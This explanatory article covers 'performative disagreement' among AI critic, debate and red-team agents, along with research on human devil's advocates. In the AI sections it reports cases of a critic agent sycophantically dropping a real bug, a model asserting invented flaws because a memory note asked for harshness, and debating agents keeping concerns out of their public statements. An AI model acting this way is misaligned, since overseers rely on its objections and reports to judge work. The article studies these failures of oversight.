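# Performative disagreement among AI agents assigned to criticise, debate or red-team

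## What performative disagreement is and why it can go unnoticed

Performative disagreement looks like a challenge but gives the overseer no information about whether the work is sound. Among AI systems, it arises from a common way of checking work. A developer has one language-model agent (a model that carries out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a code runner) produce something, and has other agents find fault with it, argue against it or attack it. Developers do this partly because models produce more than people can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. At that volume, the person responsible for the result may see little more than a record that an agent objected and that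 somebody dealt with the objection.

### Where agents are told to disagree

Suppose a coding agent proposes changing an online shop's software so that it resends a card payment when the bank doesn't reply. A critic agent, a model instance instructed to find faults in another's work, reads the change and either objects or lets it pass. A human maintainer then acts as the judge, the model or person who reads the arguments and decides.

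Some systems add a second agent to check the reviewer's work. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a protocol in which a reviewer agent reviews code and a critic agent audits the review. The two exchange revisions for up to five rounds, and the coding agent can't edit the code until they finish. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern about a real bug. The reviewer answered with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug.

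Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several model instances exchange arguments before they give an answer or a judge decides. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes two uses of it, one of which is to get better answers. In the standard method described in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), several agents answer independently, read one another's answers and arguments, revise, and then vote. A common prompt, reproduced in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), presents the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asks for an updated answer. This wording doesn't require agents to disagree, so any disagreement comes from their different initial answers. Qian's experiments add that requirement by instructing agents at some turns to stress-test a peer's position.

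The other use of debate is to oversee a system whose work the overseer could not check alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a game in which two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The human sees only the one line of argument that both agents chose to dispute, not every consideration for and against each place.

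The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They also draw an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge can do only quick (polynomial-time) checks. One agent supplying evidence can then settle problems in the class NP, while two agents debating for a polynomial number of steps can settle everything in PSPACE, which contains NP and which theorists believe to be much larger. The theorem assumes optimal play, which deployed agents are not guaranteed to achieve. If play is optimal, each objection is the best one available, and an agent that objected only for show would lose.

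A red team is a group or agent assigned to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses. Developers can also assign agents to attack other agents' findings. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), some agents search software for security holes, and others are assigned to refute each reported hole. In one case, more than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously endorsed a supposed vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single empirical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

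### Four tests of an objection

In the online shop example, the critic might write, "If the bank charges the card but its reply never arrives, the retry charges the customer again. Block the reply in the test environment and two charges appear." This is a substantive objection, a specific, checkable claim of a flaw that bears on the decision, and the critic would not have made it if the flaw were absent. The maintainer can act on it. The critic might instead write, "Error handling could be more robust, and edge cases deserve further thought." This is a token objection, made to fill the role. Token objections may be generic, trivial, invented or certain to be dropped.

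In practice, the more specific an objection is, the easier it is to check. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of short programs and classified 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without a counterexample that anyone could try. Another 14.1% faulted the code for breaking a requirement that was not in the task description. These objections were false, but they were specific enough that a reader could easily disprove them by looking for the requirement in the description.

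An objection can also be true but irrelevant to the decision. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) gives the example of a model that found a simple three-line fetch operation repeated in several functions and suggested moving it into a separate function. The suggestion may be right, but few maintainers would delay a release for it. Similar objections arise in reviews of research papers. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), human reviewers weigh the main body and the appendix differently, while language models treat the whole paper as one unit. Some of the resulting complaints point to real problems, so whether an objection would change the decision is a better test than where in the paper it comes from.

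The hardest test of an objection is whether it depends on a real flaw. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a case that fails this test. The model Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument ten times with nothing saved from earlier conversations. It never asserted a flaw, and it praised the argument for rejecting a false dichotomy. When a saved note said the user wanted harsh criticism, the model asserted a flaw under all ten versions of the note, and in one condensed example it called the same move a straw man. That objection was specific and a reader could check it, but the note had produced it, since the argument was unchanged.

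One objection can't show whether a critic's response depends on the work under review, because that requires knowing what the critic would have written about different work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) allows that comparison with 114 pairs of small hardware designs, written in a language that describes circuits. Each pair contains a correct and a buggy design for the same specification, and a reviewing model sees one design at a time. The results also show that a right verdict can rest on a wrong objection. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a design whose reset was faulty, but both cited a legal language construct as the defect and never mentioned the reset. Such cases were a minority, since 94% of the correct detections across twelve models named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, a weak reviewer, labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy and correctly explained only 41%.

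### Mistakes, sycophancy and finding nothing

Another comment in *A Note on Code Quality Score* warned of a memory leak because the code used the C++ keyword "new", which normally allocates memory. This code used a variant that builds an object in memory already set aside, so the warning was false, though it was specific, checkable and would have been important if true. Strictly speaking, it fails the test of dependence, because the critic objected when there was no flaw. But unlike a token objection, it was triggered by something in the code, and the critic presumably would not have raised it if the keyword had been absent. Honest mistakes like this make a critic's objections less informative, but the objections still carry some information as long as flawed work draws more of them than sound work does.

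Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user or peer regardless of the merits. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between debating agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned purpose. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes an agent named Hegemon that was assigned to be an adversary but spent the debate agreeing with everyone. This is a failure of oversight, but it is easy to spot because the transcript shows that the adversary never opposed anything. Performative disagreement is harder to spot because the transcript does contain a challenge. It can also be sycophantic, as when a critic finds fault with sound work because its user asked for harshness.

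A critic that reads the payment change carefully, finds nothing wrong and reports as much has done its job. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the company's cloud coding agent, so its silence on the other 64% can be informative. A developer who instructs a critic to raise at least one problem every time loses that information.

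### Sincerity is a separate matter

The word "performative" suggests insincerity, which has long been a concern in research on human groups. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), for example, compared people who held a minority view with people assigned to voice one. For an overseer, though, whether an agent believes its objection (sincerity) is a separate question from whether the objection is informative (substance). A critic that rated the payment change as fine may still find the double charge when instructed to attack it, and the maintainer can check that finding by running the test, whatever the critic believed. A critic convinced that all retry logic is broken would be sincere, but its objection would not help the maintainer.

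Experiments can partly test sincerity in models, at least in the sense of consistency. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, asked four models 300 subjective questions, five times each and again in paraphrase, and kept the 145 on which every model held a stable view. The models then debated. They persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the view they had already given. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own view higher in quality, especially clarity and relevance. Because the questions had no right answers, neither measure shows whether the arguments brought a judge closer to the truth.

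*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) studies sincerity by comparing agents' public statements with their off-the-record answers. Some agents had to argue for positions with planted weaknesses, such as a climate bill with no defined means of enforcement. In some cases, agents said off the record that they had taken their public stance because of their role. One explained that "my role depends on maintaining coalition unity". Such an agent maintains its role fidelity, the degree to which its text argues the assigned position, but leaves out of its public statement a concern the overseer would have wanted to hear.

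The label "performative disagreement" therefore describes what objections do for the person relying on them, and does not imply that any agent is pretending. Studies of related problems use other terms. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, distinguished genuine from contrived dissent by how it arises. Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code over-correction. Qiu and Gill use "false consensus" for agents that converge without sufficient evidence, as their critic and reviewer did. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same phrase for a vote in which one early, confident, wrong message influenced later ones, so that a large majority may provide little more evidence than a single voter. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, states that agreement reached purely by mutual persuasion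 "adds confidence without adding evidence".

### How a full log can hide the loss

Two numbers describe how well a critic's objections track flaws. The hit rate, h, is the share of flawed items to which it objects, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound items to which it objects. If p is the share of all items that are flawed, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw once the critic has spoken or stayed silent:

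P(flaw, given an objection) = h·p / [h·p + f·(1 − p)]

P(flaw, given no objection) = (1 − h)·p / [(1 − h)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p)]

Suppose 20 of every 100 changes to the shop's software are flawed, and a critic objects to 80% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones. It makes 16 justified objections and 8 false ones, so a change it objects to has about a 67% chance of being flawed, up from 20%. Of the 76 changes it lets pass, 4 are flawed, or about 5%. The maintainer can therefore use the objections to decide which changes to examine.

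If the critic instead objects to 95% of flawed changes and 95% of sound ones, it raises 95 objections across 100 changes, 19 of them to flawed changes. The probability that a change is flawed is then 20% whether or not the critic objects, the same as before the review. Yet nearly every change in the log has been challenged, and a manager who counted only the flawed changes that drew an objection would find 19 out of 20 and prefer this critic to the useful one.

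A critic that approves everything also leaves the probability at 20%, even though all its reviews are favourable. Tanveer (2026) tested a reviewer that came close to this in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. A model answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, 52 of them correctly, and reviewers of different strength accepted or rejected each answer. The weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote fluent, hedged reviews and rejected only two answers. Its reviews changed none of the final results and doubled the cost, though with a longer prompt it had returned mostly empty text.

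The table applies Bayes' rule to the three invented critics and to error rates that Mahmud measured on hardware designs and Tanveer measured on mathematics. In each case, it assumes that 20% of the work is flawed.

| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: tells flawed from sound | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
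| Invented: objects to nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Invented: approves everything | 0% | 0% | never objects | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking, hardware | 97.4% | 1.8% | 93% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, hardware | 98.2% | 58.8% | 29% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on its own answers, mathematics | 85% | 35% | 38% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 56% | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 4% | 0% | too few objections | 19% |

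Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 catch almost the same share of bugs, so an overseer who tracked only missed bugs could not tell them apart. But an objection from Claude Haiku 5.5 is close to decisive, while one from GPT-4.1 raises the estimated chance of a bug only from 20% to 29%. GPT-4.1 is still more useful than a critic that objects to everything, because its approvals are strong evidence that the code is sound. A team can learn these rates only by testing the critic on work whose flaws the team already knows.

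The arithmetic assumes an overseer who registers only whether the critic objected. An overseer who reads the objections can do better if they are specific enough to check. The 19 flawed changes are still in the pile, and a good description of the double charge would reveal one of them, but the overseer would also have to check the other 76. Trębacz and colleagues write this trade-off as an expected value. A finding is worth showing when the probability that it is correct, times what it saves, exceeds the cost of having a person verify it plus the probability that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. They accepted a reviewer that catches somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy one.

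Bad objections can also go unnoticed because nobody acts on them. When Tanveer had the answering model review its own work, it wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. It returned 15 of them unchanged and replaced the other three with wrong ones. Someone counting only the spoiled answers would have found three out of 100 and thought the reviewer fairly safe. The loss is obvious when people have to check every report. *Refute-or-Promote* recounts that the software project curl permanently closed its programme of rewards for finding security holes after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

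## Devil's advocates in human groups

Organisations used devil's advocates long before developers assigned AI agents to object. A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever their own view. Psychologists call this contrived dissent, as opposed to authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the opposing view and voices it without being asked.

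Their experiments test whether contrived dissent helps a group as much as authentic dissent, and whether it helps more than no dissent at all. The two answers differ, so it matters what each experiment compared the devil's advocate with.

### The same words from a dissenter and an advocate

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before starting to test them in 1998 with three graduate students. Nemeth recounts the work in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight options in $75,000 steps, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The team knew from pretests that people pick low sums in this case,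 and every participant began below $150,000.

Each participant saw messages that the experimenters had written in advance, and the participants never exchanged arguments with each other. After the first ballot, a participant learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. The remaining member, person B, either agreed or argued for a high sum. When B argued for a high sum, participants learned either that this was B's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

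Afterwards, each participant listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and coded each one as internal (the participant's own) or external (a paraphrase of the case material or someone's comment). They also coded whether the thoughts favoured the participant's own position or considered both sides. People who had faced an authentic dissenter generally had the most internal thoughts and considered the two sides in a balanced way. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

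Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy seems to do the reverse of what its users want, because people end up convincing themselves that they were right all along. The comparison Nemeth reports doesn't quite establish this. It shows that people defended their position more against a devil's advocate than against an authentic dissenter. To test whether an advocate hardens opinions, the researchers would have to compare people who faced one with people who heard no dissent. The experiment included groups without dissent, but Nemeth's article doesn't give that comparison. The result is therefore good evidence that an assigned objection does less than a sincere one, but weak evidence that it does harm.

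Participants in the compensation experiment also did not know what the advocate really thought. They may have assumed that B privately agreed with them, and the follow-up by Nemeth and colleagues tested whether that mattered. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, again by computer, while an accomplice typed dissenting comments from a script. The accomplice appeared either as an authentic dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one who openly agreed with the majority but argued the opposite on request, and one who openly believed the position the experimenter had asked them to argue.

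The only difference between this last advocate and the authentic dissenter was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role. Both had held the view from the start, everyone knew it, and both gave the same arguments. Nemeth writes that most people would have expected the two to have the same effect.

After the discussion, participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality. Authentic dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three kinds of advocate. Nemeth found no significant differences among the advocates on any measure, even between those known to believe the argument and those known not to.

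Because the script was fixed, neither the content of the objection nor the dissenter's known belief can explain the gap. The remaining explanation is how people treat an objection once they know that somebody was told to make it. In Spirituality & Health, Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows none of the courage of real dissent, and that listeners engage less because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth compares discovering that someone really disagrees to a smack on the head that starts people rethinking. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

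If a devil's advocate's arguments lose force because the audience knows she is playing a role, they should keep their force when the audience thinks she is sincere. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a case that fits this in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*. She persuaded a class to ban devil's advocacy for the rest of the year by arguing that nobody should take seriously a speaker who doesn't believe what she is saying. Callard was playing devil's advocate at the time and did not believe the argument.

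Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether anyone reached a correct decision. The injury case has no correct sum, and a longer list of solutions does not necessarily contain a better one. Nemeth's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage of authentic dissent was, or whether the experiment was too small to detect differences between the three kinds of advocate. A reviewer of Nemeth's book at AIER, an American economics institute, hesitated to rely on such experiments because so many findings in psychology have failed to replicate, but granted that failures elsewhere are not a reason to discard a particular result.

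Because the dissent was scripted, the comparison is clean, but no participant argued with a dissenter who could answer back. Reading a contrary opinion on a screen may be quite different from having to reach an agreement with the person who holds it.

### Groups whose members really disagree

A group of German psychologists including Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt studied people who had to reach an agreement. In their 2002 experiment on productive conflict, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. The experimenters ran both kinds of group with and without a devil's advocate procedure, so they could observe real and assigned disagreement separately and together.

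They measured biased information seeking, which is a group's habit of looking for material that supports the option it already prefers. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than the devil's advocate did, and confidence explained an important part of the effect. That fits Frey and Schulz-Hardt's (2001) summary of their research on groups of two to seven people, where the bias was stronger among like-minded members and grew with their confidence and commitment. They also report that the devil's advocate reduced the bias, though less than real disagreement did, which is a milder verdict than Nemeth's.

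Authentic and contrived dissent may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it. They asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three with similar or differing preferences. Some groups assigned a member to be devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups with both differing preferences and an advocate. One reading is that an advocate helps members raise doubts they already have but cannot create doubts where there are none. The paper leaves open whether the reduced escalation was rational, since sticking with a losing investment is sometimes the right choice.

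None of these measures shows whether dissent leads groups to the right answer. To test that, many researchers use a hidden profile, a task whose right answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985. In their experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided among members.

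Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, built such a task around an airline choosing a pilot for long-distance flights. Candidate C has seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the other three candidates, A, B and D, each have four strengths and six weaknesses, so C is clearly the best. But each of the three committee members sees only part of this information. All of them know the four strengths of A, B and D, but the six weaknesses of each are divided among them, two per member. They all know C's three weaknesses and one of C's strengths, and the other six strengths are divided in the same way. Each member therefore sees four strengths and two weaknesses for each of A, B and D, and three of each for C.

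In pretests, 62 of 71 students picked C when they were given the whole file, but only 9 of 83 did when they were given one member's share, so the partial information steered students away from C as intended.

In the main experiment, 447 students studied their part of the file, named their preferred candidate and handed the file back. The experimenters then formed groups of three according to these preferences. They told the groups that members held different information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they required a unanimous choice. They discarded 14 groups because of problems with the video recordings, which left 135.

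| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had the whole file | 19 | 19 (100%) |

In the second row's groups, every member initially favoured a wrong candidate, yet these groups chose C, the right one, more than three times as often as the groups that agreed. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three favoured different candidates.

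The video recordings suggest how this happened. Groups that agreed from the start tended to settle on their shared favourite. In one of them, members told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts. On average, groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54% of the available information, while groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and brought up 71%. Members of groups that disagreed also learned more from one another, remembering between them about 9.5 facts that they had not been given, compared with 5.2 in groups that agreed. They were also less inclined to keep repeating points that everyone already knew or that suited their own preference. As a result, groups that disagreed brought out more facts about C, and the amount of discussion about C statistically accounted for the gain in correct decisions.

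A wrong objection can therefore improve a decision by prompting other people to share what they know, even though the objection itself contains nothing useful. This works only if the listeners hold facts they haven't yet shared, as they always did in the pilot task. A group whose members have all read the same file has no unshared facts to pool, so an objection to its choice would have to be right, or at least lead somebody to reread the file.

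The difference between 7% and 26% is large but only just statistically significant (p = .044, against the usual threshold of .05). If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen C, it would not have been significant. The statistical evidence is much stronger for the gain from having a member who favoured C, from 26% to 62%. However, the experimenters could not randomly assign people to favour C. They had to use the few who preferred C on the basis of partial information, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

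Earlier attempts had produced mixed results. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recount that Stasser and Titus expected conflict to help, but groups with two opposing camps solved the task in 12% of cases and groups without them in 24%. One explanation, from a later reanalysis, is that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by distributing facts, but at most 15 of 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of opinions. In a 2002 study by Felix Brodbeck and others, groups succeeded in 50% of cases when all three members disagreed, in 5% when one differed from the other two, and in none when everyone agreed. But there were only three options, so when all three members disagreed, one of them always favoured the right one. The 2006 experiment removed this flaw by adding a fourth option. Klocke (2007) again found that initial disagreement improved small groups' decisions, this time with no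 other intervention by the experimenter.

The evidence that pooling information improves group decisions is stronger than the evidence that dissent itself does. Nicholson cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups made better decisions when members pooled more of the information that only they held, with a correlation of .56. The correlation was weaker, at .25, for how much the discussion focused on that information. Anything that gets people to pool what they know should therefore help, and an assigned advocate might do that as well as a sincere dissenter. The 2006 experiment doesn't settle this, because all the disagreement in it was genuine.

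### An advocate compared with no advocate

Brian Waddell, Michael Roberto and Sukki Yoon tested an assigned devil's advocate in a hidden profile task, a murder mystery by Stasser in which group members hold different clues. Control groups received Stasser's original instructions, while in the other groups the experimenters told one member to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently (Roberto 2012, *Devil's Advocates*). Groups with an advocate did much better than the control groups.

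The result casts some doubt on the view that role-playing is useless, but it has limits. Roberto says that the researchers did not observe what the advocates did, so nobody knows whether the advocates objected to the favoured suspect or just asked the others what they knew. The instructions allowed either, and asking what others know is closer to chairing a meeting than to dissent. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, caution that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is better hidden. They recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking.

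Management researchers had found benefits from assigned conflict for decades. Much of their work compares devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the challenger also presents a rival plan. The usual alternatives are a consensus approach, in which the group talks freely until it agrees, and an expert approach, in which it receives a single unchallenged recommendation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the existing experiments and a 1996 review by Katzenstein as evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites the same Katzenstein review for the view that the research on devil's advocates is mixed.

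*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) followed fast-advancing middle managers over several rounds of strategic planning. Groups assigned to use dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. However, they were less willing to accept their group's decisions. With experience of the three approaches, the managers made better decisions in less time and reacted to the process more favourably.

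Valacich and Schwenk (1995) found in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternative solutions to a business case and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. In a student thesis, *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, Kasi (2018) gave 148 people in groups of four the Lost at Sea survival exercise. Groups with an assigned advocate produced more accurate solutions but reported less cohesion, while trust did not change significantly. Kasi suggests using advocates in groups that meet once rather than in teams that must keep working together.

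The evidence is less clear on which form of assigned conflict works better. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in 1989. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that those with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. A 1986 experiment had found that dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and found that laboratory experiments favour the devil's advocate, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, and the field studies used practising managers with real leaders, so the disagreement may come from the settings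 as much as from the techniques.

Much of the conflict between this literature and Nemeth's disappears once each experiment's comparison is set beside its result.

| Experiment | Compared the assigned advocate with | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth, injury compensation | An authentic dissenter using the same words | Thoughts listed afterwards | Authentic dissent produced more balanced thinking |
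| Nemeth and colleagues, management problem | An authentic dissenter using the same words | Number and quality of solutions | Authentic dissent did better |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2002 | Real disagreement among members | Bias in seeking information | Real disagreement reduced it more |
| Schweiger and colleagues | Free discussion until agreement | Quality of decisions | The advocate did better |
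| Valacich and Schwenk | An unchallenged expert recommendation | Alternatives considered, quality of the choice | The advocate did better |
| Waddell and colleagues | No advocate | Performance on a murder mystery | The advocate did better |
| Kasi | No advocate | Accuracy on a survival exercise | The advocate did better |

Devil's advocacy did worse than authentic dissent but better than no organised dissent. Ranking authentic dissent first, contrived dissent second and no dissent last would explain both results. The 2002 experiment and the summary by Frey and Schulz-Hardt support that ranking for biased information seeking. For decision accuracy, the ranking is inferred from experiments with different tasks and participants, because none of the experiments in the table measured all three conditions on a problem with a known answer. None of the later experiments repeated Nemeth's scripted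 comparison either, so only one experiment supports the finding that a sincere advocate does no better than an insincere one.

It is also uncertain whether dissent caused the improvement in the lower half of the table. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that devil's advocacy imposes a structure on the discussion, and that structure may explain the improvement. A group that must hear a critique before it votes can't settle the matter immediately. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that includes groups following an equally strict procedure without anyone objecting.

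### What the advocate stands to gain

The scripts in Nemeth's experiments held the quality of the objections constant. Outside the laboratory, an advocate has to find the objections, and how hard they look may depend on what they stand to gain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie develop this point in *Wiser* (2015). A sincere dissenter wants to change the group's mind, whereas an assigned advocate has only been told to make the opposing case and can do that without persuading anyone.

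Suppose a board is about to buy a smaller company. A director who thinks the purchase is a mistake has a reason to read the company's accounts closely, because finding a serious problem could stop the deal. If the chair instead asks a director to play devil's advocate, that director can fulfil the role by saying that mergers often disappoint and that the two firms have different cultures. The board then approves the purchase, and the minutes record that someone challenged it.

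The difference can be put in simple terms. Let e be the effort that goes into finding an objection, c(e) its cost, q(e) the probability that the objection changes the decision, and V the value of that change to the objector. Then:

Sincere dissenter's gain = q(e)·V − c(e)

Assigned advocate's gain = R − c(e), provided that an objection is made

R is what the advocate receives for performing the role, such as the chair's thanks. It doesn't grow with effort e, so an advocate who cares only about R does best with a token objection, making the least effort that still counts as objecting. The dissenter keeps working as long as the added chance of success is worth the added effort.

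Real people also have motives that the formula leaves out. An assigned advocate may take pride in the work, want to look clever or come to believe the case, and a sincere dissenter may be lazy. The formula describes the incentives the role creates, and it suggests two ways to change them. One is to reward winning. Spirituality & Health mentions red teaming as Sunstein and Hastie's stronger version of the devil's advocate, in which teams try to defeat one another and a team that loses has not done its job. But a team rewarded for winning gains from any persuasive objection, including a misleading one.

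The other way is to tie everyone's reward to the quality of the decision. *From Groupthink to Collective Intelligence*, a Deloitte Review interview with Sunstein, lists rewarding group success among the book's remedies, beside red teams and devil's advocates. The students who chose a pilot had a small incentive like this: if their group picked the right candidate, each member entered a draw for one of 25 music vouchers. A dissenter therefore gained nothing by persuading the group to pick the wrong one. Most organisations can't easily copy this, because they learn whether a decision was right only years later, if at all.

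The incentive argument concerns advocates who put too little work into their objections, while Nemeth's results concern listeners who put too little into answering them. Better incentives would address only the advocate's effort, so if Nemeth is right, the board might still dismiss an excellent objection because the chair had asked for it.

### Official dissenters

The oldest and most famous official dissenter was the Catholic Church's devil's advocate. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church began examining everything negative about candidates for sainthood in 1587. God's advocate could argue for the candidate, and the devil's advocate argued against, for instance by claiming that the reported miracles were fraudulent. This was one of several safeguards in a process that could take decades or centuries. The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983, when it streamlined the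 procedure.

The Church later heard instead from an authentic dissenter, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud. It invited him to argue against her and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism still led to better scrutiny of the evidence, but this is a guess. The dates and duties of the office are documented, but there is no measure of how many unworthy candidates the devil's advocate stopped, or how many the Church has let through since. Even a change in the number of new saints after 1983 would prove little, because the rest of the procedure changed at the same time.

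Critics of devil's advocacy most often cite the case of George Ball, an under secretary of state in the Johnson administration who opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War. James Thomson, a former official who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, described Ball's position in a 1968 article in *The Atlantic*, "How Could Vietnam Happen?" Thomson wrote that once Ball began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to give his views from time to time. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had given the case against the war a full hearing, but the escalation continued.

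Ball believed what he said, so he was not a devil's advocate in the sense of the experiments. He had set out his views in a long, unrequested memorandum in October 1964. In his memoirs he explained that Johnson called him a devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not think the administration was divided, and he resented later writers who treated his dissent as an exercise. He therefore resembles the advocate in Nemeth's management experiment who was known to believe the argument. Being cast in the role may have reduced his influence.

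The memorandum and Ball's continuing opposition are documented. Thomson's account of why the arrangement suited everyone is an insider's interpretation, and he said he was assuming how Ball felt. Johnson may also have weighed Ball's arguments seriously and rejected them. One case can't show what would have happened if nobody had used the label.

Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, largely because senior analysts held to a theory that Egypt was not ready for war. The service then set up a small review department whose officers write papers against the prevailing assessment. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the department employs experienced officers whom the other analysts respect, and that its papers go directly to the director of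 military intelligence and to senior decision-makers. This addresses some of the usual worries about devil's advocates, since an able officer with access to the top is harder to ignore than a colleague picked arbitrarily for the role. But Kuperwasser was describing his own service, and he doesn't say how often the department was right. The service had the department when Hamas's attack surprised it in October 2023, so having one doesn't guarantee that the service will foresee an attack. But this failure doesn't show whether the weakness lay in the department's objections or in the response to them.

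In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that colleagues are likely to indulge and disregard an institutional devil's advocate, since they know that the objection will come whatever the evidence. He saw a related problem in warning systems. Making them more sensitive lowers the risk of a surprise but produces more false alarms, and eventually people stop reacting. When an office challenges every assessment, its objections carry no information, like those of the critic that objects to nearly everything, so it is sensible for a busy minister to ignore them.

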